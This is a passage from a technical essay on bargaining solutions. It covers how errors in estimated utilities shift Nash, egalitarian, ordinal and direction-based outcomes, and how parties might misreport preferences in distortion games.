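Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, tested this with four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised benefits for some income groups and not others. Suppose a worker who loses her job can expect to spend a fraction τ of the time that follows on benefits. A higher benefit improves her fallback directly during that time, and also raises the wages she can negotiate in later jobs. Together, these effects imply that one more dollar of benefits should raise her wage by

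$$\frac{(1-\varphi)\tau}{1-(1-\varphi)(1-\tau)}$$

Jäger and colleagues estimate τ at about 0.10. They set φ to 0.1 because earlier studies found that workers' pay rises by about 10 cents when their firm's productivity per worker rises by a dollar. With these values, the model predicts an increase of 48 cents, or 24 cents if it allows for time out of work without benefits. The actual increase was less than 1 cent, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 3 cents.

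An analyst could keep unemployment as the fallback by changing φ, but the formula would then require φ to be about 0.91 for an increase of 1 cent, and 0.77 even for 3 cents. Neither value can be reconciled with the evidence on productivity. The estimate of 0.1 is also ambiguous, because different utilities can take the place of bargaining weights, as Chiappori and colleagues show. In an unweighted Nash solution with a risk-neutral employer, a worker would also get a tenth of the surplus if her utility were her monetary gain raised to the power 1/9.

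The mistake is more likely to be in the assumed fallback. An employed worker's real alternative may be an offer from another firm or further negotiation, and benefits would then matter much less. But Jäger and colleagues found that wages barely responded to benefits even among people hired out of unemployment. These workers had no current job to fall back on, so competing offers cannot easily explain their wages.

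## Choosing an outcome when the estimates are uncertain

Several sets of utilities will usually fit the same data about equally well. If they all lead to nearly the same agreement, it hardly matters which set we use, so we should first check whether a small error in the utilities can cause a large change in the outcome.

### Do small errors cause small shifts?

A bargaining solution is continuous if small enough changes in the feasible set and the disagreement point barely move its outcome. A change in the feasible set is small if every point of the old set is near some point of the new one, and vice versa. De Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983), in *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*, cite a proof by Jansen and Tijs that the Nash solution is continuous. Its weighted versions, which maximise $(x_1-d_1)^t(x_2-d_2)^{1-t}$ for some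 t strictly between 0 and 1, are also continuous.

Continuity fails at the extremes, where one party takes as much as it can. Suppose the first party has all the power and the feasible set is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The efficient outcome is (1, 1), so the second party also gets 1. If we move the corner at (1, 0) to (1.001, 0), the first party prefers that corner, and the second party's utility drops from 1 to 0.

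*Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) treats it as well known that the egalitarian solution is continuous if the parties can always throw utility away. For two parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also continuous, because small changes in the feasible set and the disagreement point change the best-case values only slightly. *Continuity of bargaining solutions* (Jansen and Tijs, 1983) discusses the continuity of several well-known solutions.

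The utilitarian solution is not continuous in the estimated utilities. As we saw, when both utilities are linear, overestimating B's utility even slightly gives B the whole unit, and underestimating it slightly gives the whole unit to A. No rule for breaking ties removes this jump. It is harmless by the utilitarian standard, because every split has the same true total. More generally, if every estimated total is within e of the true one, the chosen outcome's true total is at most 2e below the maximum. The parties may still care a great deal about which of two outcomes with equal totals they get.

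These results are about closeness between feasible sets, but an analyst usually thinks about closeness between utility functions. Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, find that the egalitarian and Nash solutions are also continuous when closeness is measured between utility functions. For the egalitarian solution, they first shift the two functions to agree at a reference outcome. For the Nash solution, they use two reference outcomes, so that changes of scale make no difference either. However, their definition of continuity is weak, because it requires only that the rule be continuous under some measure of distance, and every rule is continuous under a measure that places any two different functions far apart. Their measure for the Nash solution also puts the utilities s and −s at distance zero, so it makes sense only if we already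 know which reference outcome the party prefers.

Continuity implies that enough data will settle the outcome, but it doesn't determine how much is enough. Suppose A's utility from a share s of one unit is $s^\alpha$, with a true α of 1, and B's utility is 1 − s. We repeatedly ask A to choose between half the unit for certain and an even chance of the whole. A's choices are Boltzmann-rational with a known noise level of 0.1, on a scale where the whole unit is worth 1. After 100 answers, our estimate of what half the unit is worth to A has a standard error of 0.02. This gives errors of about 0.06 in α and 1.4 percentage points in A's Nash share. With 25 answers, the error in the share is 2.9 points. For the same number of answers, five times as much noise makes the error about five times as large.

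### Averaging over candidate utilities

Suppose that, given the data, A's utility is equally likely to be s or √s. B's utility is still 1 − s and both fallbacks are still worth zero, so A's Nash share is 1/2 if A's utility is s and 1/3 if it is √s.

We could average the two candidates and bargain with the result. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, do something similar for a program that negotiates on a user's behalf. The program holds a probability distribution over the user's possible utilities, each between 0 and 1, and maximises "expected expected utility", as they call it, following Boutilier. The first expectation is over the opponent's possible responses and the second is over what the user might want. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* describes how to get such a distribution by turning a user's rankings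 into random utility values whose spread reflects the uncertainty.

In our example, the product of A's average utility and B's utility is

$$\frac{s+\sqrt{s}}{2}\,(1-s)$$

which is largest when A gets 0.410. But the scale of each candidate is arbitrary. If we write the second as 10√s, it represents the same preferences but dominates the average, and A's share falls to 0.345. By choosing the scales, an analyst could justify any share between a third and a half.

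Averaging the logarithms of the gains avoids this. We then maximise

$$\tfrac12\ln s+\tfrac12\ln\sqrt{s}+\ln(1-s)=\tfrac34\ln s+\ln(1-s)$$

and A gets 3/7, or 0.429. Multiplying a candidate by ten only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the share stays the same. The rule amounts to treating the two candidates as separate people who each have half of A's bargaining weight.

The table also includes two other methods. One computes the Nash share under each candidate and averages the shares. The other scores each split using the candidate that gives it the lower product.

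| Method | Second candidate written as √s | As 10√s | As ½√s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the utilities | 0.410 | 0.345 | 0.440 |
| Average the logarithms of gains | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Average the Nash shares | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Use the lower product | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

Averaging utilities is less arbitrary if we choose the scales for a reason. In the first column, the scales give both candidates the same value for no deal and the same value for the whole unit. If we match them at no deal and half the unit instead, A gets 0.425, which is not far from 0.410. The lower product is more erratic, because a change of units alone can switch the result from one candidate's answer to the other's. Averaging the shares works well for a quantity such as money, but the average of two contracts may not be a contract anyone could sign.

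Averaging logarithms also has a drawback. It rules out any outcome that gives A no gain under even one candidate, however improbable, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Suppose A's utility is certainly s, but there is a 1 per cent chance that A's fallback is worth 0.7 instead of zero. Averaging logarithms then gives A a share of about 0.705, because it rules out every share of 0.7 or less. Averaging utilities gives A 0.5035 and accepts a 1 per cent risk that A will walk away. Most people in B's position would rather take that risk. Averaging logarithms is therefore a sensible default when the candidates differ in curvature, but not when they differ in the fallback.

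In the original example, a compromise share of 3/7 keeps the Nash product within 3 per cent of its maximum, whichever candidate is right. Choosing the best share for the wrong candidate would leave the product 8 or 11 per cent below its maximum, depending on which candidate is right.

### Asking another question

An analyst can also collect more data before choosing. Baarslag and Kaisers work out when this is worthwhile. In their example, a program trades energy with a neighbour on Alice's behalf. It can offer deal x, whose value to her it knows, or deal y, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. Before choosing, it can ask Alice, at a cost, whether y is worth more than 0.75.

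Suppose x is worth 0.7 and the neighbour would accept either deal. Without asking, the program offers y, which is worth 0.75 on average. If it asks and Alice says yes, y is worth 0.875 on average. If she says no, y is worth only 0.625 on average, so the program offers x instead. Asking therefore gives an average of 0.7875, which is 0.0375 more than not asking, so it is worthwhile if answering the question lowers Alice's utility by less than that. If x were worth 0.6, the program would offer y whatever she said, so asking would not improve the result.

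Similarly, learning A's curvature exactly would raise the Nash product by less than 3 per cent over the compromise, so a long interview with A would hardly be justified. When the surplus is small, the time is better spent asking about the fallbacks, for the reasons given earlier.

### The pessimistic Nash method

When an AI system has to serve many parties, there are too many candidates to list in a table. Zhong and colleagues use a range of plausible rewards for each party and plan for the worst combination. Their method chooses a policy, here one response to each prompt, for M parties who have each compared n pairs of responses.

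1. The method starts by estimating each party's rewards. A list of d known numbers, called features, describes each response to a prompt. Party m's reward for a response is a weighted sum of these features plus the fixed constant discussed earlier. The method fits the weights $\theta_m$ of all the parties at once, using the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the weights are combinations of only r underlying patterns, which all parties share, so comparisons from one party help to estimate the rewards of the others.
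2. It then builds a confidence set around each party's estimated weights. The set contains all weights within a certain distance of the estimate, where the distance counts a difference heavily if that party's comparisons tested it often and lightly if they rarely did. The set is therefore wide in directions that the data barely cover.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any weights in the confidence sets could give the Nash objective:

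$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M}\ \prod_{m=1}^{M} V_m(\pi;\theta_m)^{1/M}$$

Here $V_m(\pi;\theta_m)$ is party m's expected reward from policy π if its weights are $\theta_m$.
4. It picks the policy with the best worst case.

All the values are positive and each party's weights can vary independently, so the product is lowest when every party's value is at its lowest. In effect, the method subtracts a safety margin from each party's estimated value. The margin is larger for policies about which the party's comparisons provide little information. Without it, the method would tend to choose policies whose value it had overestimated, as happened with the best-case values earlier.

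Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

J is the true Nash objective, the geometric mean of the parties' values. The policy π* maximises J, and the method picks π̂, so the left side is the welfare lost through estimation error. The sign ≲ means "at most a constant multiple of". C* measures how badly the data cover the best policy, for the party whose data cover it worst. As before, there are n comparisons per party, r shared patterns, d features and M parties.

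Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. If some parties supply fewer comparisons than others, n is the smallest number that any party supplies, so a single party that supplies few or no comparisons weakens the guarantee for everyone.

The middle term shrinks as the number of parties grows, because the method uses all the parties' data to find the patterns they share. With 4,096 features, 3 patterns and 1,000 parties, the first two terms in the brackets add up to about 316. Fitting each party separately would replace that sum with 4,096. With only 24 features and 24 parties, the sum is about 38, compared with 24 for separate fitting, so pooling the data doesn't improve the bound. These comparisons ignore constant factors and are only rough. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$. Even with very many parties, their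 own guarantee is a factor of √r above this limit, so a better one might be possible.

The same bound holds if we replace the Nash objective with the average of the parties' values or with the lowest value. The bound limits the loss of welfare, which can be tiny even when the outcome moves a long way, so it doesn't show that the utilitarian solution is as robust to sampling noise as the others. When A and B divide one unit, a split of 40:60 has a geometric mean of 0.49, only 2 per cent below the maximum of 0.5. For the utilitarian solution, the loss is zero even if one party gets everything. The choice of objective therefore still matters despite the equal bounds, and Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on the chosen welfare function.

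For the guarantee to hold, the analyst must know which party made each comparison, the parties must answer honestly, and the constant in the rewards must be right. The rewards must be weighted sums of the features, and the comparisons must test every feature. The parties' preferences must differ enough to reveal all r patterns.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from 24 parties in three groups with conflicting preferences. There were 3 prompts and 9 possible responses to each, which makes 729 policies. Half the parties supplied n comparisons and the other half 2n, with n ranging from 150 to 3,000, and the researchers repeated each setting 100 times. Their method lost less Nash welfare than the alternatives at every sample size. The loss from fitting each party separately shrank with more data, but pooling everyone's comparisons into one reward function left a substantial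 loss however much data there was, even when each party had equal weight.

The simulation is good evidence for keeping the parties separate and for sharing patterns between them. It is weak evidence about pessimism, because the three alternatives all used best estimates without a margin and also lacked the shared patterns. A fairer test of pessimism would compare the method with a version without the confidence sets.

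### Who benefits from a safety margin

With a single user, a safety margin only adds caution, but with several parties it also affects who gets what. Subtracting a fixed margin from A's utility for every deal has the same effect as raising A's fallback by that margin. If the parties would otherwise split one unit evenly, this raises A's share by half the margin. So if we know little about A and use a margin of 0.2, but know B well and use 0.05, A gets 57.5 per cent. The party whose utility we have measured worse gets more, although nothing suggests that it needs or deserves more. Fixed margins don't change the utilitarian solution, because they lower the total utility of every deal equally.

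The margins in Zhong and colleagues' method vary from policy to policy, so the effect can differ. If A's margin is a fifth of its share s, A's cautious utility is 0.8s. This only rescales A's utility, so the Nash split stays even. But if A's past deals all gave it about 30 per cent, we trust our estimates near that share, and the margin might grow by 0.2 for each unit of distance from it. A's cautious utility for larger shares is then 0.8s + 0.06, and the Nash solution gives A about 46 per cent. A does worse here because the margins favour outcomes close to its past deals, which were bad for A.

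A cautionary margin applied as a percentage of the gain over the fallback, with the same percentage for every deal, favours no one but also leaves the Nash outcome unchanged. Any margin that does change the outcome moves utility from one party to another, so the arbitrator should check which party gains before using it.

### Evidence from automated negotiation

Programs that negotiate for people often have to work from a ranking of a few possible agreements, because few users would answer hundreds of questions. In *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues tested how well a program can reconstruct a user's utilities from such a ranking.

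In the simulated energy cooperative, two residents negotiate how much energy one will sell the other in each of several time periods, and of what type. With two periods there are 147 possible agreements, and with four, 7,203. The user's utility for an agreement is the sum of separate utilities for its parts. The program looks for utilities for the parts that give every agreement at least as high a total as the one ranked below it. If no such utilities exist, the user has made an inconsistent judgement somewhere, and the program minimises the total size of the violations. To fix the scale, the program learns which agreement the user likes best and sets its utility to 1.

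Many solutions satisfy these conditions, including one that gives every agreement a utility of 1, so the estimate depends on which solution the software returns. In practice, the estimates were good. In the larger problem, a ranking of about 50 of the 7,203 agreements, less than 1 per cent, was enough to rank them all almost perfectly, because the program had to estimate only 31 part utilities.

Tsimpoukis and colleagues then had the program negotiate for 180 rounds against an opponent that never accepted. The program lowered its demands as time ran out. In each round, they measured the difference between the utility it demanded and the utility it would have demanded if it had known the user's true preferences. With 50 comparisons, the differences added up to 0.120, or less than 0.001 per round. A simpler method, which assigned points to each part of an agreement based on the agreement's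 rank, had a total of 2.564, or about 0.014 per round.

These figures show how closely the program followed its intended strategy, but they do not measure how far an estimated Nash solution would be from the true one. The study's accuracy measures are a poor substitute. Tsimpoukis and colleagues report the correlation between estimated and true utilities and the correlation between the two rankings. If all shares are equally common, the utilities s and √s have a correlation of 0.98 and their rankings have a correlation of 1, yet mistaking s for √s moves A's Nash share from a half to a third.

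Assuming that utilities add up across the parts of an agreement partly protects against this mistake. A user who would give up a little energy in the morning for a little more in the evening reveals how the two differences in utility compare, and taking the square root of the total utility would generally break the additive pattern. But a user whose rankings fit that pattern perfectly may still be averse to risk about the total, and rankings of agreements with certain outcomes cannot reveal that.

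## Bargaining from rankings and directions instead of utilities

A bargaining solution that used only the parties' rankings of the possible agreements would not be affected by errors in the curvature of their utility functions, because rankings have no curvature. Economists call such a solution ordinal. It picks the same outcome when we replace any party's utility function with another that ranks the outcomes in the same order, even if we change each party's function in a different way.

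### Shapley's argument for two parties

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that no reasonable ordinal solution exists for two parties if the solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. To see why, suppose A and B divide one unit, with A's share s worth s to A, B's share worth 1 − s to B, and no deal worth zero to both. Changing the utilities to √s for A and 1 − √s for B preserves both rankings, because A still prefers larger values of s and B smaller ones. The new utilities also add up to 1 at every split, and no deal is still worth zero to both. The feasible set and the disagreement point are therefore unchanged, so the solution must pick the same pair of utilities.

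Suppose the solution picks 0.5 for each party. With the original numbers, A gets half the unit. With the new ones, √s = 0.5, so A gets a quarter. An ordinal solution has to give A the same share both times, which requires s = √s, and this holds only when s is 0 or 1. An efficient ordinal solution must therefore give everything to one party. Safra and Samet point out two other ordinal rules in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, but one always picks no deal and the other gives both parties their best-case values at once, which is impossible.

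The argument applies to any formula whose only inputs are utilities, so a two-party solution that avoids curvature errors needs some other kind of information. Preferences over lotteries don't avoid these errors, because an analyst who misjudges a party's risk aversion gets those preferences wrong too. Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, redefined Nash's solution to start from the feasible alternatives instead of utility numbers. But their definition still describes the players by their preferences over lotteries, as Grant and Kajii explain in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*.

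### Three parties

With three parties, an ordinal solution can be efficient and treat everyone alike. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, describes the best-known one, the Shapley-Shubik solution, which works in rounds:

1. Start from the disagreement point. Find a utility level for each party such that any two of them can just reach their levels while the other one stays at its disagreement utility.
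2. Put these levels in place of the disagreement point and find new levels in the same way.
3. Keep going. The levels converge to an efficient outcome, which is the solution.

If three people divide one unit and get nothing without a deal, the first round gives each a level of 1/2, because any two can have half each if the third has nothing. All three cannot have 1/2 at once. The next round gives each 1/4, because any two can have a quarter each if the third has half. The next two rounds give 3/8 and 5/16, and the levels converge to 1/3.

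Each round depends only on which combinations of levels are just feasible, and relabelling the levels doesn't change that. If an analyst misreads the first person's utility as √s, the Shapley-Shubik solution still gives that person a third of the unit, whereas the Nash solution gives a fifth. The procedure fails for two parties because the first round moves from the disagreement point to the two best-case values and the next round moves back, so it never settles.

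The analyst still has to place the fallback in each party's ranking. If the first person is indifferent between no deal and a share of 0.3, the share they get from bargaining rises from 0.333 to 0.533. Overestimating this equivalent share by 0.1 adds about 0.067 to the bargained share. But the analyst can find the equivalent share by asking which share would be just as good as no deal, without asking about gambles.

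Kıbrıs shows that no ordinal solution satisfies all three of Nash's other axioms. The obstacle is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If we apply that axiom only when the efficient outcomes used to construct the solution remain available, the Shapley-Shubik solution is the only ordinal solution that satisfies all three. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, reports infinitely many less symmetric ordinal solutions for three parties. The Shapley-Shubik solution also has some support as a prediction. Vidal-Puga (2015), in *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule*, describes a game of offers between pairs of players whose equilibrium approaches this solution as the three players get more time to agree.

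With four or more parties, several sets of levels may meet the condition in a round. Safra and Samet prove that at least one always does. They combine the sets by taking each party's lowest level if the round started from a feasible point and its highest level if it started from an infeasible one. None of this helps a union and an employer, because there are only two parties.

### Counting places on a list

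Two parties choosing from a short list can bargain using each option's position in their rankings. Kıbrıs and Sertel (2006), in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives*, study a rule called the unanimity compromise. Each party begins by accepting only its favourite. If the two favourites differ, each also accepts its second choice, then its third, until some option is acceptable to both. If the parties rank five contracts in opposite orders and both rank "no deal" last, they settle on the middle contract.

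The rule can pick a contract that one party considers worse than no deal. If one party moves no deal up to second place, the parties agree only when they get down to their fourth choices, and that party prefers no deal to both of the contracts they then have in common. Kıbrıs and Sertel also consider a version that first removes every option that either party ranks below no deal. In this example, that leaves only the favourite contract of the party that ranks no deal second.

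Removing unacceptable contracts leaves a different weakness, because the outcome depends on how finely someone has divided up the options. If two near-copies of the first party's favourite, each slightly better for the second party, are added to the original five contracts, the parties meet at the first party's old second choice instead of the original middle contract, even though neither party's ranking of the original five has changed. With infinitely many options, counting may not work at all. Kıbrıs and Sertel prove that on a domain that includes countably infinite lists, no rule can always choose a finite set of outcomes without depending on the options' names.

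### Following directions

When the outcomes are points in a space, such as places on a map or combinations of wages and hours, we can also measure how far apart they are. Gupta and colleagues use these distances in their direction-based bargaining solution, in which a mediator moves a proposed outcome step by step. The mediator knows only each party's ideal outcome and the direction in which that party would most like to move from the current proposal.

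1. The mediator finds each party's ideal outcome, $x^*_i$, and chooses a starting proposal.
2. At the current proposal, $x_k$, the mediator finds each party's preferred direction, $g_i(x_k)$. This is an arrow of length 1 that points the way the party's utility rises fastest, or zero if the party is already at its ideal.
3. The mediator multiplies each arrow by the distance from the proposal to that party's ideal, adds up the results and moves the proposal a small step that way:

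$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha_k\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_k-x^*_i\rVert\,g_i(x_k)$$

4. The mediator repeats the last two steps until the pulls cancel. The number $\alpha_k$ sets the size of each step.

In the earlier example of the meeting place on a road, A lives at 0 and B at 1. When the proposal is at 0.2, A pulls it towards 0 with a weight of 0.2 and B pulls it towards 1 with a weight of 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the proposal moves by 0.06 to 0.26, and it eventually reaches 0.5. Without the weights, the two pulls would cancel everywhere between the homes, and the proposal would stay wherever the mediator started.

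Curvature errors have no effect because an increasing transformation of a party's utility multiplies its gradient by a positive number, which can change the gradient's length but not its direction. The transformation also leaves the party's ideal outcome unchanged. Shapley's argument does not rule out this invariance because the method uses distances between outcomes as well as utilities.

The mediator can estimate directions by proposing small changes and asking each party whether it prefers them. Gupta and colleagues cite several algorithms that do this to any desired accuracy for smooth utilities, including some that tolerate wrong answers. Noise could still mean that the mediator has to ask many questions. If a change is worth a tenth of a noise unit to a Boltzmann-rational person, she says she prefers it only 52.5 per cent of the time, and it takes about 1,600 answers to distinguish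 that from indifference by two standard errors. Larger changes get more consistent answers, but those answers are less informative about the direction at the current proposal.

### What directions can find

No algorithm that uses only directions can find the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every problem (Proposition 1 of Gupta and colleagues). Transforming one party's utility can move the Nash solution while preserving that party's ranking. Every direction then stays the same, so the algorithm returns the same answer for the original and transformed problems, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Squaring A's cost on the road is such a transformation. It also leaves the cost of no deal at 1, so an algorithm given the costs of no deal as well as the directions still could not distinguish the two problems.

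The direction-based method instead searches for Pareto stationary outcomes. At such an outcome, some weighted average of the parties' gradients is zero, so no small move raises every party's utility to first order. If each party's utility is twice differentiable and strictly concave, the outcome is also Pareto optimal.

According to Theorem 1, the method converges from any starting point to the set of outcomes where the pulls cancel, provided that

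- the set of outcomes is convex and the efficient ones lie in its interior,
- each cost is twice differentiable and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola,
- each gradient changes at a bounded rate,
- and the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

Since transforming a cost doesn't alter the path, it is enough that some increasing transformation of each party's cost meets the conditions on costs.

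The published proof has a gap, however. To show that the combined pull keeps shrinking, it uses an inequality that has to hold for every small change in the outcome. Gupta and colleagues check the inequality for changes along a party's preferred direction and at right angles to it, but not for mixtures of the two. It can fail for mixtures, for instance at the point (1, 1) if a party wants to minimize x² + 100y². The proof therefore doesn't establish the whole theorem, though the method may still converge. The gap doesn't matter when outcomes lie on a line, because each party's pull is then its ideal minus the current proposal, so the proposal settles at the average of the ideals.

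Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, extend the theory to non-convex costs. They prove only that a subsequence of the proposals converges to a Pareto stationary point, so the proposals keep returning close to that point but might not settle there. The result can also depend on where the mediator starts, because there may be several possible end points. Transforming a cost is therefore guaranteed to leave the result unchanged only if the starting point and step sizes stay the same.

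### The experiments

In their first experiment, Gupta and colleagues placed ten simulated agents on a plane. Each agent preferred to be near the centre, about 0.5 units from agents in its own group (odd or even) and about 2.7 from agents in the other. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and direction-based solutions all produced balanced formations. They then squared the size of the odd agents' costs while keeping the sign. This shifted the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formations in favour of the odd agents, but the direction-based formation stayed balanced.

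The Nash solution shifted because the costs were all negative and the fallback cost was zero, so the transformation squared every odd agent's gain. In a product of gains, that is the same as counting each odd agent twice. The direction-based result had to stay the same because the transformation didn't change the directions. The method's convergence is more informative, since the costs were not convex and Theorem 1 didn't apply.

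The second experiment tested directions estimated from comparisons. A mediator divided a fund between 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks on behalf of ten simulated investors. Each investor weighed risk against expected return, based on real prices over periods of five days to eight years. For 100 random groups of investors, Gupta and colleagues compared the portfolio reached with exact directions to the one reached with directions estimated from 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 comparisons per investor at every step. They divided the distance between the two portfolios by the distance from the starting portfolio to the one reached with exact directions.

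The error fell with more comparisons and rose with more stocks. Its median stayed below 1 even with far fewer comparisons than stocks, but this is a low standard, because the mediator would get an error of 1 by leaving the starting portfolio alone. A run could also last 1,000 steps, so at 100 comparisons per step each investor might have to answer 100,000 questions, which no person would do. A program could answer for the investor, but someone would first have to infer the investor's preferences, and the program's directions would be only as good as that inference.

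Murthy and colleagues tried the approach on a simulated robot arm that had to learn ten tasks at once. They treated each task as a party and, in some runs, transformed the reward for one task. The table gives the average share of tasks the robot completed.

| Task with transformed reward | Directions | Nash | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% | 95% |
| Reaching a target | 85% | Training failed | 70% |
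| Opening a window | 92% | Training failed | 83% |
| Inserting a peg | 70% | Training failed | 57% |

Using directions reduced performance somewhat when the rewards were well scaled and improved it a good deal when they were not. The fall to 70 per cent shows that the protection is limited. Murthy and colleagues transformed the reward at each moment, but a robot's success depends on rewards over time, so transforming each reward can change which behaviour has the highest total. An analyst who distorts the step-by-step rewards in inverse reinforcement learning can change a party's ranking in the same way, and the party's directions will then be wrong too.

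These results also don't provide evidence for weighting by distance. The version on the robot took a single step in each round, starting at a point equally far from every task's temporary ideal, so the weights were equal. The rule then reduced to the unweighted sum of arrows that left the two people on the road wherever they started.

### Halfway between what?

A city plans a square park with sides of up to 100 metres. One resident wants it as small as possible and another as large as possible. Let x be the length of a side in hundreds of metres, so the ideals are 0 and 1. The direction-based method gives x = 0.5, a park of 2,500 square metres. But planners could also describe the same parks by their area, x². The ideals are still 0 and 1, so the method gives x² = 0.5, or x = 0.707. That park covers 5,000 square metres, twice as much as the first. The residents' preferences are the same in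 both cases, and the Nash solution would not change.

Even a change of units can matter when there are several issues. For two parties, the pulls cancel only if the arrows point in opposite directions and the distances are equal, so the method picks an efficient outcome equally far from both ideals. Suppose an employer wants to give no pay rise and no extra leave, and a union wants a rise of a dollar an hour and an extra week of leave. If the rise is w dollars and the extra leave is h weeks, let the employer's loss be w² + 4h² and the union's 4(1 − w)² + (1 − h)². The method proposes a rise of 80 cents and a fifth of a week, which is one working day. If the mediator measures leave in working days instead of weeks, the proposal becomes 94 cents and 2.4 days, which is better for the union on both issues even though neither side's preferences have changed.

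The method is in effect an egalitarian solution that uses distance instead of utility. The mediator sets the common scale by choosing how to measure the outcomes.

When a party always wants more, its ideal also depends on the limits of what is feasible, so changing those limits can change the outcome. If wages can be anywhere from $20 to $40 an hour, the worker's ideal is $40, the employer's is $20 and the method gives $30. If a new rule caps wages at $35, the method gives $27.50, although $30 is still allowed. Gupta and colleagues state in their Theorem 2 that the method satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives when it has only one possible end point. But they assume that the efficient outcomes lie inside the feasible set, which excludes cases like this one, where a limit is somebody's ideal.

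The method also doesn't use the disagreement point. Gupta and colleagues include a cost of disagreement in their definition of the problem, but it doesn't appear in the update rule. In the road example, suppose A's cost is x² and disagreement costs A 0.1, so A will refuse any meeting place beyond x = 0.316. The method still picks 0.5, which A refuses because it would cost 0.25. If B's cost is (x − 1)² and disagreement costs B 1, the Nash solution is about 0.18.

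If the method considers only places that A would accept, A won't refuse the proposal, but the mediator must still decide where to put B's ideal. If B's ideal stays at 1, the proposal is the limit of what A would accept, 0.316, and A gains nothing over no deal. If the mediator moves B's ideal to the nearest acceptable place, the proposal is 0.158.

Using directions protects a mediator against curvature errors, but the fallback no longer influences the compromise and the mediator has to choose a measure of distance. This may be worthwhile when choosing a meeting place on a map, since kilometres are a natural measure and both people have to travel them. It is much less attractive for a labour contract. Misreading A's utility as √s moved the Nash split of one unit by a sixth, while measuring a park by its area instead of its side moved the direction-based compromise by a fifth of the range. An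 analyst can at least test an estimate of curvature by offering the party a few gambles, but the parties' behaviour cannot show whether leave should be counted in days or weeks.

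## People who act to influence what is inferred

The errors discussed so far are unintentional. But a union has a reason to change its choices if it knows that an arbitrator will infer its utilities from them and use those utilities to set its wage. More data won't remove the resulting error, because the union keeps producing it.

### Pretending to be risk neutral

Economists study this problem with distortion games. Each party reports a utility function, which may be false, and an arbitrator applies a bargaining solution to the reports. The parties then judge the outcome by their true utilities. If they are dividing a single good, everyone knows that each party wants more of it, so under a scale-invariant solution a party can gain only by misreporting the curvature of its utility function.

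Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two parties divide a single good under the Nash solution, declaring a linear utility is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other declaration does better, whatever the other party declares. Yakar Kannai proved a similar result in 1977 for several goods when everyone's ranking of the bundles is known. Both results assume that the arbitrator accepts only concave utility functions, which exclude a taste for risk.

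Looking more risk averse lowers a party's share, and a linear utility is the least risk-averse one that the arbitrator accepts. Declaring it guarantees A at least half of the unit, because A gets half if B also declares a linear utility, and any other declaration by B only helps A. B can reason in the same way, so they split the unit evenly.

If A's true utility is √s and B's is linear, A gets a third of the unit by being honest and half by lying, which raises its true utility from 0.577 to 0.707. B has no room to exaggerate and loses a sixth of the unit, so Gómez describes the result as biased towards the party that could lie. The arbitrator could have chosen an even split without collecting any data, though such a split may well be fair.

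A linear declaration is also best under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Under the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, a player gains more by lying about scale. Suppose both true utilities are linear and the analyst measures them relative to the noise in each player's answers. If A answers so erratically that its estimated utilities shrink to a tenth of their true size, the egalitarian solution gives it 91 per cent of the unit being divided. Under the utilitarian solution, A does better by appearing more consistent than it is, and could get everything.

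Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie would claim only to be risk averse or risk neutral. In his version of the game, the parties can also claim to like risk, and a coin toss decides who gets everything if their declarations make the feasible set non-convex. This game has no dominant strategy, and whoever commits first has an advantage. If B commits to a utility function that reaches half its maximum only at a share of 3/4, the Nash solution gives B at least that share. A can do no better than accept 1/4, which is worth the same to A as the coin toss.

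### Several goods

With several goods, people can also lie about which bundles they prefer. Sobel (1981) proved in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that if both parties start with equal incomes, any market equilibrium under their true utilities is also an equilibrium of the game in which they choose which utilities to report. The result holds for a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

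For example, suppose A and B inherit an orchard and a vineyard. If A gets fractions x of the orchard and y of the vineyard, its utility is $x^{3/8}y^{1/8}$, and B's utility is $(1-x)^{1/4}(1-y)^{3/4}$. If both declare their utilities honestly, the Nash solution gives A 60 per cent of the orchard and 14 per cent of the vineyard. If each instead started with half of each property and traded, the two properties would have the same price, and A would end up with 75 per cent of the orchard and 25 per cent of the vineyard.

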